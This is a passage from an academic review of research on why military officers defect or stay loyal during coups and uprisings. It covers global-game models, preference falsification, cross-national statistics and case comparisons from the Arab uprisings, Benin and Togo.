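Insiders also have to guess at b and k. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) extends a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a challenger takes power if he can win over even one member of the ruler's inner circle. The challenger can offer a great deal immediately, but he can't credibly promise to keep his new supporters. In Zeilberger's example, the inner circle has 300 members drawn from a pool of 10,000, so a defector has a 3% chance of a lasting place. If the members are certain that the ruler will keep them, he can buy their loyalty cheaply and has about 20,780 units of revenue left for himself. If they think he is as likely to drop them as the challenger is, he must match the challenger's best offer and has nothing left. A persuader can therefore change a minister's estimate of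 his own stakes by convincing him that he will be purged next, even if the ruler has no such plan.

### One set of interests, two outcomes

Suppose that a regime will fall if 40% of a large officor corps joins a move against it, and that all the officers know this figure and have the colonel's payoffs. If each expects the rest to join, success looks certain, so everyone joins and the regime falls. If each expects the rest to stay out, the move looks sure to fail, so nobody joins and the regime survives. Either expectation proves correct, and each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no officer could do better by changing his own choice alone. Nothing in the payoffs favours one outcome over the other. The same two equilibria exist if every officer has the general's payoffs, because the general too would join a move that was sure to win.

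Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, calls a regime of this kind "fragile". Other regimes are so weak that they fall whatever anyone does, or so strong that they would survive even if everyone joined. Structure determines which group a regime belongs to, and expectations determine whether a fragile regime falls. This is close to what O'Donnell and Schmitter meant by underdetermined change. It also leaves much room for persuasion, since an announcement can bring down a fragile regime without changing anyone's interests if everyone expects everyone else to act on it.

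The economist Kuran (1989) explained how a country can pass from general obedience to general revolt with little warning. People who hate a regime may support it in public because nobody wants to be the first to object. The regime can then look unshakeable even though a minor shock would destroy it. Suppose that ten ministers all want the ruler gone. One will say so whatever the others do. Two will speak once two colleagues have spoken, and the other seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first minister speaks, nobody follows, and he loses his job. But if one of the pair who needed two colleagues quarrels with the ruler and now needs only one, he speaks as well. The other member of the pair follows, then the minister who needed three, and so on until all ten have spoken.

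In this example, at most one minister has changed his opinion of the ruler. The others have only learned what their colleagues were prepared to do. Kuran applied this idea to eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist rule had misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. In such a setting, a persuader only needs to reveal feelings that already exist, without turning anyone against the ruler. But he needs to know which minister to approach, which is hard to find out because the ministers hide their feelings.

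Kuran also warned that a revolt exposes so many hidden conflicts that almost any writer can afterwards build an explanation to fit almost any social theory. Finding that a defector had been passed over for promotion is weak evidence that the grievance decided when he left, since loyal colleagues may have had the same grievance and kept quiet. Edmond's reservation is that the regime in these models is essentially passive. A real ruler could replace the outspoken minister with his cousin and find out who had recently quarrelled with him.

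### How private doubt can leave a single outcome

The two equilibria depend on the assumption that every officer knows exactly how strong the regime is, and knows that the others know it too. In 1993 the economists Carlsson and van Damme showed that if each person instead has a slightly different private estimate of its strength, only one equilibrium may remain. They called such games global games. The reasoning is easier to follow if we measure the regime's strength, θ, as the share of officers who must join to bring it down.

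1. Each officer forms his own estimate of θ, perhaps from the mood of his unit, and it comes out a little too high or too low.
2. An officer whose estimate is far below zero thinks the regime will collapse anyway, so he joins. One whose estimate is far above one thinks it can't fall, so he stays out.
3. An officer with a slightly higher estimate than the certain joiners realises that some colleagues are bound to join. This improves the odds enough for him to join too. The officer just above him reasons in the same way about him, and so on up the scale. Reluctance spreads downwards in the same manner from the officers who are certain to stay out.
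4. The two chains of reasoning meet at one cutoff. Everyone with an estimate below it joins, and everyone above it stays out.

The payoffs determine where the chains meet. An officer exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether most colleagues have higher or lower estimates than his own. If the estimates are very precise, he will regard every turnout from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If it takes 25% of officers to bring down the regime, he therefore gives the move a 75% chance of success, which is the colonel's threshold for joining. If all the officers are colonels, they will bring down any regime with a strength below 0.25. If they are all generals, the cutoff for regime strength is 0.1. The general formula for this cutoff is b/(b + k).

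Edmond sets out the standard case in two conditions. The cutoff estimate is x*, the regime falls if its strength is below θ*, the joining threshold is t, the precision of the estimates is α, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An officer at the cutoff must believe the chance of success is exactly t, so Φ(√α(θ* − x*)) = t. When the regime's strength is θ*, the share of officers with estimates below x* must be just large enough to win, so Φ(√α(x* − θ*)) = θ*. The terms in brackets are equal and opposite, so t and θ* add up to one, which gives θ* = 1 − t = b/(b + k).

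A regime that falls if 20% of its officers defect will fall when those officers are colonels, who face a penalty of 3, but survive when they are generals, who face a penalty of 9, even though both groups have equally good information about it. When everyone knew the regime's strength, raising the penalty from 3 to 9 did not settle the outcome. In this model, the increase saves every regime with a strength between 0.1 and 0.25. The officers still act on their expectations of one another, but those expectations now follow from the payoffs and the regime's real strength. A general is cautious partly because he knows that the other generals face the same penalty. He may truthfully tell an interviewer later that he stayed loyal because he thought nobody else would move. In this model the size of the penalty explains that belief, even though his answer sounds like evidence for the choice account.

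The two models therefore have different implications for persuasion, even though they use the same payoffs. With common knowledge, a groundless rumour can topple a fragile regime if everyone acts on it. In the global game, a rumour that leaves the officers' estimates of the regime's strength unchanged has no effect. Winning over one officer has no effect either, because the model contains so many officers that no individual matters. This feature comes from the mathematics and would suit a large army better than a junta of twelve. Przeworski's tenth man decides the outcome, and in Zeilberger's model a single defector is enough. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) describes work by Corsetti and colleagues on currency crises, in which one large speculator intensifies an attack by mobilising many small ones. The commander of the capital's garrison may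 have a similar influence on junior officers.

### Messages that everyone sees

There is only one outcome as long as officers rely mainly on their private estimates. In Baker and colleagues' version, everyone knows the average strength of regimes like this one, and actual strength varies around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single outcome is then guaranteed if the errors in private estimates have a standard deviation below about 2.5, an easy condition to meet. But if public news reduces the standard deviation of beliefs about the regime's strength from 1 to 0.2, then by the same algebra the standard deviation of private errors must be below about 0.1, or two self-fulfilling outcomes may return. Malis and Smith (2022) describe this as a standard result, and it matters for their study of foreign powers that publicly give an incumbent diplomatic support.

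A broadcast therefore differs from the same words spoken privately to each officer. An officer learns something about the regime either way, but from a broadcast he also learns what all his colleagues have just heard, and can guess how they will respond. Naunihal Singh's account of coups as coordination games, which a later section examines, depends on this difference.

In *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (2014), Casper and Tyson model citizens deciding whether to protest and elites deciding whether to stage a coup against the same leader. A protest pools what many citizens know and shows the result to all elites at once. Casper and Tyson show that elites "overreact" to the protest because it is public. An officer who sees a full square gives it more weight than it deserves as evidence about the regime, because he knows the other officers have seen it too.

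If this is right, protest should have a larger effect where the press can report it, and Casper and Tyson find that the link between protests and coups is stronger in countries with free media. A correlation between protests and coups alone would be weaker evidence, because protest also changes an officer's payoffs. He may have to order his men to fire on a crowd, and that alone could explain why coups follow protests, but it would not so easily explain why press freedom makes a difference. Still, countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, including how severely they punish failed plotters, so the result supports the theory but does not isolate the effect of information.

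Well-informed citizens can also deter a coup. In *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, citizens may protest against a ruler, but they may also protest to restore him after insiders remove him in a palace coup. A general considering a coup therefore has to estimate how both the public and his colleagues will react.

### Deceiving people who expect it

A ruler can also try to distort the private estimates. Take the regime of strength 0.2 that faces an army of colonels and is about to fall. If the estimates are very precise and the ruler secretly raises each by 0.1, the officers will put his strength at about 0.3, and nearly all of them will stay out. If they expect the extra 0.1, they will subtract it and he will gain nothing.

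Edmond found that such manipulation can work even on citizens who know that the ruler has reason to lie. In his model, only the ruler knows his true strength, and exaggerating it takes resources. The weakest rulers don't exaggerate because they would fall anyway, and the very strong have little need to. Those in between exaggerate by different amounts, so a citizen who is sure that the ruler is lying still doesn't know how much to subtract. If the resources needed are proportional to the size of the lie, all the rulers who exaggerate produce the same distribution of estimates, so citizens can't tell them apart. As the estimates become very precise, every regime that could survive does, including those that a tiny share of the population could bring down.

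Manipulation can also backfire if the citizens' estimates are poor and each further exaggeration takes more effort than the last. Rulers would then do better if they could bind themselves not to attempt it. Manipulation also works only if the citizens cannot act as one. Edmond shows that a single person who could force a change of regime, and who had one very precise reading, would work out the ruler's true strength and discard the lie, so every fragile regime would fall. A dozen generals who meet each week are more likely to pool what they know than a million strangers are, provided that they dare to be frank, which Kuran's ministers did not. A ruler who hopes to deceive his gatekeepers therefore has good reason to keep them apart.

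The same analysis applies when the ruler is the plotter, as in Seoul. The move against him is then a collective refusal, and exaggerating his strength means making the takeover look further advanced than it is. Lee gave Cho this kind of information, whatever his purpose, when he told him that other troops were already inside the Assembly. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) examines a more powerful manipulator, who can commit in advance to any rule about what people will learn. A ruler with a loyal press might come close to having that power, but a plotter improvising by telephone at midnight could not.

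Lukyanov and Makhmudova model a ruler and an opposition leader who both send messages, competing to shift citizens' estimates in opposite directions. Some citizens will attack the regime regardless, and neither leader knows how many. The leaders spend on messages only when these could alter the result, which excludes regimes so weak that they must fall or so strong that they cannot. In the case that Lukyanov and Makhmudova solve fully, where the burden of attacking is half the benefit of success, the two sides communicate equally at the tipping point, so their messages cancel out. (They write in their abstract that a regime on the brink of collapse sends no propaganda, which does not match this solution.) They also assume that citizens take every message at face value, and admit that this may overstate what propaganda can do. The citizens in Edmond's model are much more suspicious, so his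 result is better evidence that deception can succeed.

Threats also convey information. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov 2025) models a ruler who can visibly make an attack more costly, for instance by strengthening his security forces. The added danger discourages people from attacking, but they may also infer that he is frightened. Lukyanov finds that when people's private estimates of the ruler's strength are poor, a more aggressive measure helps strong rulers and harms weaker ones, and that when the estimates are precise, it helps nobody. The model also has many equilibria, so the payoffs no longer determine a single outcome. A ruler who doubles the guard changes both his officers' payoffs and their beliefs, so an observer who sees them obey cannot easily tell which change caused it.

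### Whether people reason this way

The global game's single outcome depends on people following a very long chain of reasoning about one another. Baker and colleagues summarise the laboratory tests. Heinemann (2024) found only limited support for the theory's predictions of how people behave in coordination games. Helland and colleagues (2021) reported that players' choices often fit better with a model of "k-level" reasoning, in which people think only a few steps ahead. (This k is unrelated to the cost of failure.) The simplest player in this model assumes that the others act without much thought and responds to that. A slightly more sophisticated player assumes that the others are players of the simplest kind.

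Stopping the chain of reasoning early can greatly change the outcome. Suppose that each officer has a very precise estimate of the regime's strength and assumes that half of his colleagues will join more or less at random. He will join if the regime needs fewer than half of them, so any regime with a strength below 0.5 will fall, whether the penalty for failure is 3 or 9. If he assumes that only a tenth will join, only regimes with a strength below 0.1 will fall. An officer who thinks one step further, and expects his colleagues to reason like this, arrives at almost the same cutoff. The initial guess about other people therefore decides the outcome, and the penalty hardly matters. Someone who could change that guess, with a rumour or a forged order, would have considerable power over whether the regime falls.

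The experiments do not show what guess officers would start from. Laboratory subjects do not risk a court martial, and they have not spent twenty years learning which of their colleagues keep their word. Officers might think further ahead than these players did because the stakes are higher, or less far because they have only minutes to decide.

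## Cross-national statistics: how much institutions and stakes predict

If position and stakes largely determine who defects, researchers should be able to predict defection well from factors they can measure across many countries, such as how a ruler organised his armed forces, how much he spent on them and how many people were protesting.

How well institutions and stakes predict defection depends partly on what a dataset counts as defection. Many studies use NAVCO, a dataset of violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments. It records a security defection when part of the army, paramilitaries or police switches sides and openly supports the opposition. Colonel Cho's units stopped short of a bridge but joined no one, so they would not count.

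Neu (2021) argues that coups and defections during protests have different causes. Her statistical analysis covers civil resistance campaigns against authoritarian governments from 1950 to 2011. Some rulers come to power with the army's help and then build civilian parties so that they no longer need it. Their officers have lost influence but can still act together, and Neu finds them more likely to respond to mass protest with a coup, as in Mali in 1991. Other rulers take personal control of the security forces by stacking them with loyalists and favouring units such as a presidential guard. This angers many officers but leaves them too divided to seize power, so they are more likely to side with the opposition, as in Benin in 1990. If she is right, stacking affects whether disloyal officers stage a coup or defect, and a study that counted the two together might miss even a large effect.

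### Why rulers split their forces

Counterbalancing is easier to measure than most other forms of coup-proofing because researchers can count armed bodies and their members. Dahl (2016) found that regimes with rival forces suffered more defections during uprisings, and suggested that the rivalry created grievances and made soldiers harder to monitor. Lutscher (2016) found a U-shaped relationship, with the fewest defections at a medium level of counterbalancing. Rival forces that protect a ruler from coups may therefore make his soldiers less willing to defend him in an uprising.

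Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, objects that many governments split their forces for reasons other than counterbalancing. India has many separate forces because it needs conventional units to deter Pakistan and lighter ones to fight insurgents. A model that treats every split as counterbalancing would wrongly predict a high risk of defection there in the 1990s, when no defections occurred.

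Dworschak studied 928 campaign-years (one campaign in one year) from 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. His index of specialisation is twice the square root of the number of forces, plus the sum of each force's squared share of total personnel. A country with one force scores 3, one with two equal forces about 3.3, and one with two forces split 90 to 10 about 3.6. The uneven pair scores higher because a small force beside a large one is a poor counterweight but may well be a specialist unit. He also let the index's effect vary with the country's underlying coup risk, since a ruler with little fear of a coup probably splits his forces to specialise them.

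Where coup risk was very low, the predicted chance of a defection in a campaign-year fell from 76% at an index of 3 to 14% at an index of 5. Dworschak puts the probability that the effect is negative there at 98%. Where coup risk was very high, there was an 83% probability that the effect was positive. The fall from 76% to 14% is an extreme case, since defections occurred in only 22% of the campaign-years with a recorded outcome. His coefficients imply a smaller fall at the median level of coup risk, from about 41% to 16%.

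NAVCO has no recorded outcome for 336 of the 928 campaign-years, so Dworschak estimated those outcomes within the model. He reports similar results when he leaves them out. All the highest index values come from India, and the effect weakens slightly when India is excluded.

His explanation is that soldiers dislike fighting on the losing side. Specialists are more likely to defeat an uprising, so staying with the government looks safer to them. But specialised forces also tend to have better equipment and more funds, which could keep soldiers content whoever they expect to win. The regression cannot separate these two effects, though they differ in how open they are to persuasion. A false report that the capital's garrison had surrendered might undo the effect of soldiers' expectations but would do little to the effect of equipment and funds.

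### Money, conscripts and crowds

Dworschak also finds fewer defections where military spending is higher, with a probability of about 99% that the relationship is negative. But military spending is a poor measure of pay, because a government can double its budget by buying aircraft without giving a captain anything more to lose. Foreign support for the opposition multiplied the odds of defection by about four. That support could have made defection safer or convinced defectors that the government would fall.

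Conscription raises the same difficulty. Cebul and Grewal (2022) found that nonviolent uprisings were more likely to break out against governments with conscript armies, and argued that protesters expect conscripts to be reluctant to shoot. They studied whether uprisings began, not whether soldiers defected. If protesters act on this expectation, studies that cover only uprisings will include too few armies that protesters expected to shoot.

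The best-known work on protest is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. They think that large, peaceful crowds succeed partly by causing defections, since soldiers are more likely to have friends or relatives in them and less likely to fear for their own lives. But people also join a crowd because the soldiers look hesitant. A dataset with one entry per campaign, or even per year, can't easily establish whether the crowd grew first or the soldiers hesitated first.

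Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) narrowed the comparison to what they call dictators' endgames, in which nonviolent mass protest has grown so large that the ruler's survival depends on the military. These cases are more alike, but the researchers found only about forty between 1946 and 2014. Suppose that 14 of 20 armies with some feature defected, and 6 of 20 without it. The difference of 40 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 68 points, before adjusting for any other differences between the countries.

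Some scholars have also explained soldiers' behaviour by ideas rather than material factors. Lotito (2018), in *Soldiers and Societies in Revolt*, examined major uprisings since 1950 and concluded that military doctrine explained soldiers' behaviour better than capacity, patronage or ethnicity. He defines doctrine as the rules and understandings that planners use to prepare for future operations, including those against their own population. Like the organisational culture that Taylor found in the Russian army, doctrine consists of ideas that a persuader could not easily change during a crisis.

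### A global game fitted to real coups

Baker and colleagues tried to measure stakes, regime strength and information separately by fitting a global game to data. They used the Cline Center's record of coups, which covers about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021 and contains 839 coup-years (years in which a country had at least one attempt). Missing data on the other variables reduced their main sample to 5,076 country-years, of which 398 were coup-years and 173 had a successful coup.

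In the model, people attempt to overthrow the regime whenever the benefit of doing so is positive. Regime strength and the quality of information affect only whether the attempt succeeds. The benefit depends on income, growth, the age of the regime and how democratic it is. Strength depends on coup-proofing and population growth. The precision of people's private estimates depends on the year and on a national index of how reliable information is.

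The estimates for the benefit equation were the most precise. Coups were more common in poorer, slower-growing, younger and less democratic regimes. In a smaller sample of 3,243 country-years with protest data, they were also more common after years with more protests. The estimate implies that multiplying the number of protests by 2.7 would raise an 8% chance of a coup attempt to about 11%.

Baker and colleagues then used the fitted model to simulate how history might have differed if one variable had been a standard deviation higher everywhere.

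| Variable raised by one standard deviation | Change in coup-years | Change in successful coups |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy score | −7.1% | −6.0% |
| Coup-proofing | none, by construction | +15.5% |
| Information reliability | none, by construction | +0.2% |

The change for information is well within the noise, since its standard deviation across simulations is 0.7 percentage points. The standard deviation for coup-proofing is 2.5 points, but this understates the uncertainty because all 200 simulations use the same estimated coefficients. The coefficient on coup-proofing is −0.112, with a standard error of 0.043. If the number of successes changes in proportion to this coefficient, a 95% interval for the effect would be about 4% to 27%.

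More coup-proofing therefore goes with more successful coups, the opposite of what rulers intend. Baker and colleagues suggest that coup-proofing may be a symptom of coup risk, because rulers who already face a high risk of removal have the most reason to adopt it. Treating the coefficient as a causal effect would therefore be a mistake. They also tested whether coup-proofing affects the number of attempts and found almost no relationship. This could mean that it deters nobody, or that it deters many plots in countries that would otherwise have had even more of them.

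Beliefs contribute to this apparently structural result. The simulated increase in coup-proofing lowers average regime strength by only about 0.07 standard deviations. If participants kept the same cutoff for joining, a shift of that size would turn at most about 12 failed coups into successes, but the simulation produces about 27. The rest arise because participants know that the regime is weaker, expect more others to join and become readier to join themselves. Since Baker and colleagues assumed this reasoning, their result isn't evidence that real officers followed it. But it means that an effect attributed to an institution can work largely through people's expectations about one another.

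The near-zero result for information is weak evidence against the choice account. In the model, information can't affect whether anyone attempts a coup, though in practice a plotter who fears that nobody will follow him may never start. The index describes a whole country in a given year, so it can't capture a single event such as a telephone call to a colonel. The simulated improvement in information is also small, reducing the error in private estimates by only about 8%.

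Baker and colleagues also had no direct measure of how many people took part in each coup, so they treated coups labelled conspiratorial as involving under 10% of potential participants and those labelled popular as involving over 90%. All 198 conspiratorial coups in the full data failed, so the label may partly reflect how the plot ended. The estimate for information reliability relies on cases where participation and outcome did not match, but the main sample contains only three failed coups with high participation and no successful ones with low participation. The estimate loses statistical significance in most of their alternative specifications.

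Even a perfect estimate of the average effect of more reliable information on coups would not measure the effect of persuasion. More reliable information brings everyone's beliefs about the regime closer to the truth, which encourages participants in some cases and discourages them in others. A persuader wants to push those beliefs in one direction. So the average effect of accuracy could be zero even if a well-placed lie could decide any particular coup.

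### Counting rulers' mistakes

For *Democracy by mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman read histories of every episode between 1800 and 2015 that counted as democratisation under at least one of eight definitions. He asked whether rulers had chosen democracy for one of the reasons theorists propose, such as preventing revolution or settling a deadlock between rival groups, and whether their mistakes had contributed. He rated his confidence in each answer on a five-point scale from "very probably yes" to "very probably no".

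At least one deliberate-choice theory probably or very probably fitted 22–39% of cases, depending on the definition. Mistakes probably or very probably contributed in 67–85%. Some rulers called elections and lost them, while others started wars or made small concessions and then lost control of what followed. Argentina's General Galtieri expected to win the Falklands war, and his colleagues deserted him when he lost it.

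The total is 316 episodes, or 270 after Treisman corrected certain codings. Bloomberg View's *History Is Filled With Self-Destructing Dictators* gives 218, probably from an earlier draft. Treisman's *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020) explains why he excluded some cases that the standard indices include. He excluded Chile in 1909, for example, because there was no political reform. Literacy had risen until more than half of adult men met the existing requirement to vote.

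He defines a mistake broadly, as any action with a lower expected payoff than another feasible action, judged by the objective probabilities. This includes errors that result from sound reasoning about false information, but not sensible gambles that fail. One important mistake anywhere in the chain of events is enough for a case to count. The two sets of percentages can also overlap, because a ruler may choose to share power only after an earlier blunder has weakened him.

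The rule is hard to apply without hindsight. Knowing that a dictator fell after calling a referendum makes it easier to believe that he should have seen the danger. Treisman does allow that some defeats are unavoidable. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*, a first-person essay on the research, gives the example of Ecuador's president Martínez Mera, whom mass protests and strikes forced out during the Great Depression. It is hard to think of anything that would have saved him.

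Like the early transition studies, Treisman's count leaves out the rulers who stayed in power, who may have made equally bad mistakes just as often. He acknowledges that his design can explain little about why leaders make mistakes, and he makes no general causal claim.

His evidence supports O'Donnell and Schmitter's view that leaders often act in confusion, but it mainly concerns rulers' beliefs. Galtieri misjudged the war, while the officers who abandoned him may have judged their own interests accurately. In such a case, an adviser could have changed the outcome by persuading the ruler, even if nobody could have persuaded his gatekeepers.

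### Forecasting

A forecast is a harder test than an explanation because researchers can't adjust the model after seeing what happened. In May 2014, *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward 2014) forecast where leaders would gain or lose power outside the established rules between April and September. Its data covered up to 168 countries month by month from March 2001 to March 2014 and contained 45 such events, including coups, revolts and departures under pressure from protests.

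They combined seven models, each with two parts. One part estimates whether a country is at risk, mostly from slow-moving conditions such as income. The other estimates when the event will happen, mostly from conditions that change quickly. In their model of public discontent, protests brought an irregular change closer, while public expressions of cooperation within the government delayed it. Officers can see both, so both may work as the kind of signal Przeworski described.

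The forecast's top countries included Ukraine, Bosnia, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand. Thailand's army seized power on 22 May, two weeks after Beger and colleagues delivered their report. In Yemen, Houthi rebels captured the capital in September, but the president did not resign until January. Ukraine and Egypt elected new presidents, and Bosnia had no comparable upheaval. The list was useful for identifying places to watch, but Thailand had already been in open crisis for months, and one coup can't establish how accurate the method was.

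Simple accuracy scores are little help with events this rare. With 45 events in roughly 26,000 country-months, always predicting no event would be right about 99.8% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore also report how well their models rank months with an event above months without one. Even a model that ranks them well produces many false alarms. Suppose that 3 of 168 countries will have a coup next year, and that a model correctly classifies 80% of those that will and 80% of those that won't. It would flag two or three of the countries that have coups and about 33 that don't.

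Later events show that structural measures can predict some coups better than others. Mali and Burkina Faso, where soldiers seized power repeatedly between 2020 and 2022, were poor countries with a history of coups and would look risky on most lists. Gabon was much richer, and one family had ruled it since 1967, so it would have looked considerably safer on the income and durability measures that Baker and colleagues use. But its army removed President Ali Bongo in August 2023.

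### What the unexplained part contains

The variation that institutions and stakes fail to predict is an unreliable estimate of persuasion's share, because a poor measure of stakes would leave much unexplained even if stakes decided everything. In that case, a measure that had a correlation of 0.7 with officers' real stakes would account for only about half of the variation in their behaviour (0.7² = 0.49). The other half might come from debts, marriages and promises that no dataset records. The unexplained part also includes accidents, and convictions that nobody could have changed in time.

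We also can't tell from a predicted probability whether anyone was undecided. Dworschak's 14% could mean that each army in that position had about a one in seven chance of splitting. The data would look the same if one army in seven was certain to split, for reasons he didn't measure, and the other six were certain to hold. Persuasion might have changed the outcome in the first case but not in the second.

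Even if institutions and stakes predict defection well, officers may still be open to persuasion. Suppose that officers in stacked armies always stay loyal because they hear only the ruler's account of how the crisis is going. Stacking would then predict loyalty perfectly, but officers might still decide differently if they heard another account. The statistics describe what officers did given the information they had at the time. National data almost never let researchers compare officers who had similar posts and stakes but heard different accounts.

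A strong average effect can also fail to predict a decisive case. Family ties probably make most commanders less likely to turn on a ruler, but Brice Oligui Nguema, who led the coup in Gabon and then became president, commanded the ousted president's guard and was widely reported to be his cousin.

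## Case comparisons: varying the structure and holding it fixed

A dataset usually records an army's behaviour as a single entry, but researchers who compare a handful of countries can ask which units obeyed, when, and under whom. The Arab uprisings of 2011 gave them an unusually good set of cases. Barany (2011), in *Comparing the Arab Revolts*, examined the six states that saw considerable bloodshed and found that soldiers backed the revolution in Tunisia and Egypt, split in Libya and Yemen, and fired on demonstrators in Syria and Bahrain. He describes all of these regimes except Bahrain's as sultanistic, meaning ruled by a despot with no apparent term limit. The armies of these five regimes responded in three different ways, so regime type cannot explain the difference.

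### Why armies left, stayed or split in 2011

The best-known explanation is how the armies chose and promoted their officers. Bellin, in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, separates an army's capacity to put down an uprising from its will to do so. She thinks all six armies, except perhaps Bahrain's, had enough tanks and men, so the outcome depended on will. In what she calls an institutionalised army, officers rise by performance and have a career and identity of their own, so they can imagine life after the ruler. In a patrimonial army, blood, sect or shared business deals tie the commanders to the ruler, and they expect his fall to ruin them.

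In her account, the size and makeup of the crowd also matter. An army that shoots thousands of peaceful people damages its standing as defender of the nation, and recruits who resemble the protesters may disobey or desert. Patrimonial commanders will accept these risks to save the regime if their troops obey. Obedience was easy to secure in Bahrain, where both commanders and troops were mostly Sunni and most of the protesters were Shia. In Syria many commanders were Alawi, like the ruling Assad family, but most of the troops were Sunni. Bellin, who finished her article in October 2011, noted that the regime was relying on wholly Alawi units. She thought the regime would be in mortal danger if the uprising spread so far that it had to use its other units.

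Tunisia fits Bellin's account most easily, although scholars dispute who defected there. Egypt is harder to fit because its army was professional and had no family ties to Hosni Mubarak, but owned large businesses that the regime protected. Bellin says that these contrary pressures made the army's choice "quite indeterminate". On 31 January a military spokesman promised on state television that the army would not use force against the people, and Mubarak left office within two weeks.

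Others explain the same decision by different structural facts. Bou Nassif, in *Endgames*, argues that each method of preventing coups gives officers different reasons to obey or refuse during an uprising. If a ruler favours his own ethnic or religious group, its officers are likely to fight for him whatever their rank. If he pays only the generals well, he may divide older officers from younger ones. On this reasoning, Egypt's generals may have held their fire because they doubted that less privileged officers would obey. Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham (2014), in *Staying Quartered*, point to officers' resentment of Mubarak's son Gamal, who was building a patronage network in which businessmen increasingly replaced mid-level officers. They add that the army would not have wanted to endanger the $1.3 billion it received each year from the United States.

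These explanations differ in how much persuasion could have mattered. If the generals wanted to save Mubarak but doubted their troops, they might have given the order if someone had reassured them. But they needed no persuasion to let him fall if they wanted to stop his son Gamal from inheriting power.

Scholars also disagree about what the Egyptian army did. Barany says it backed the revolution. Silverman, in *The Arab Military in the Arab Spring*, thinks it tried to replace the regime, whereas Tunisia's army removed the regime there. Morency-Laflamme, a political scientist who studies Benin and Togo, counts the Egyptian army's action in 2011 as a coup that returned members of the old regime to power, and treats it as similar to repressing the opposition. A theory that predicted the Egyptian army would defect was therefore right if Barany's description is correct, but not if Morency-Laflamme's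 is.

The distinction between institutionalised and patrimonial armies also doesn't explain why patrimonial armies behaved differently from one another. Makara (2016), in *Rethinking military behavior during the Arab Spring*, objects that scholars have used "institutionalisation" as a catch-all for three separate things: ethnic stacking, the distribution of patronage, and factions within the army. In Yemen, these gave General Ali Mohsen conflicting incentives. He came from President Saleh's clan and had prospered under his rule, which should have kept him loyal, but he also led a faction that the president's son was pushing aside.

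Libya and Syria are another difficult pair, since both rulers used extreme violence but only Libya's army quickly broke apart. According to Silverman, Barany explained this by differences in the regimes' legitimacy, a category Silverman calls "notoriously slippery". The explanation is also nearly circular, because a soldier's refusal to fight is one of the main signs that he thinks the ruler illegitimate. Silverman instead compared four countries on five factors, which he admitted vary together. He tried to separate them by tracing how each one worked, and concluded that a ruler's control over his units often matters more than what the soldiers want.

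The Libyan evidence is poor for this purpose. Rebel commanders claimed that 6,000 of the army's 50,000 soldiers had left by 21 February and 40,000 by 30 May. They had an incentive to exaggerate, and NATO's bombing, which began on 19 March, gave soldiers a new reason to leave. Silverman therefore limits his main comparison to the first month.

### Ten armies and five causes

Pion-Berlin and colleagues looked beyond the Arab world and compared ten uprisings between 2000 and 2011 in which huge, mostly peaceful crowds overwhelmed the police and a ruler ordered the army to suppress them. Seven armies stayed in their barracks and three obeyed.

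| Army | Material grievances | Put the people before the regime | Thought the mission inappropriate | Mission illegal | Deterred by internal divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, Ukraine | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Georgia | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tunisia | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Argentina | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Egypt, Ecuador | partly | yes | yes | no | no |
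| Iran, Bahrain, Bolivia (obeyed) | no | no | no | no | no |

Material grievances and the view that the mission was inappropriate were each present in all seven armies that disobeyed and absent from the three that obeyed. This pattern is unlikely to be luck. If a factor were absent from three of the ten armies at random, there would be a 1 in 120 chance that they were the three that obeyed. But because both factors follow the same pattern, these cases cannot show whether both mattered or only one. Pion-Berlin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether all five factors must operate together.

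They also knew how each army had behaved when they coded its allegiance. They say they judged allegiance independently of the outcome, from past practice and military statements. But their evidence for Egypt includes the high command's statement that it would not use force against the Egyptian people. The army announced its refusal in that statement, so the statement can hardly count as a separate cause of the refusal.

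Two of the five factors are ideas about whom the army serves and what its proper work is. Argentina's officers, for example, had rejected internal policing after the "Dirty War" of 1976–83 damaged their institution. A president could not have changed that view with an hour of argument, any more than he could have changed the culture that Taylor found in Russia.

Legality seems to have mattered less. The armies of Georgia, Egypt and Ecuador disobeyed even though the law allowed their rulers to use troops. Pion-Berlin and colleagues suggest that professional identity may have outweighed the law, or that officers bet that the president would lose and a grateful successor would take over. That bet would depend on the officers' forecast, which none of the five columns measures. Obedience did not guarantee the ruler's survival, since Bolivia's president fell in 2003 even though his army had followed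 orders.

The study leaves out Libya, Syria and Yemen because the opposition there had taken up arms or part of the army had begun fighting. This is reasonable for research on armies that stay in barracks, but it also excludes the armies that broke apart, in which officers under the same national conditions made opposite choices.

### What stacking left undecided in Benin and Togo

Morency-Laflamme studied Benin and Togo, neighbouring countries whose military rulers faced demands for democracy at almost the same time. Each ruler had to accept a national conference that claimed sovereign powers. In Benin, President Kérékou gave way and lost the 1991 election. In Togo, soldiers attacked the prime minister's residence later that year, and President Eyadéma kept power until his death in 2005.

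Eyadéma had filled his army with men from his own northern ethnic group. Morency-Laflamme argues that such stacking creates a core of soldiers with a strong stake in the regime, while counterbalancing makes it possible for officers to ally with the opposition. Whether they do depends largely on trust, and they are more likely to trust an opposition that is united and peaceful, has leaders with social ties to soldiers, and promises to respect military interests. He cites an estimate that 90% of Benin's military personnel eventually stopped supporting Kérékou.

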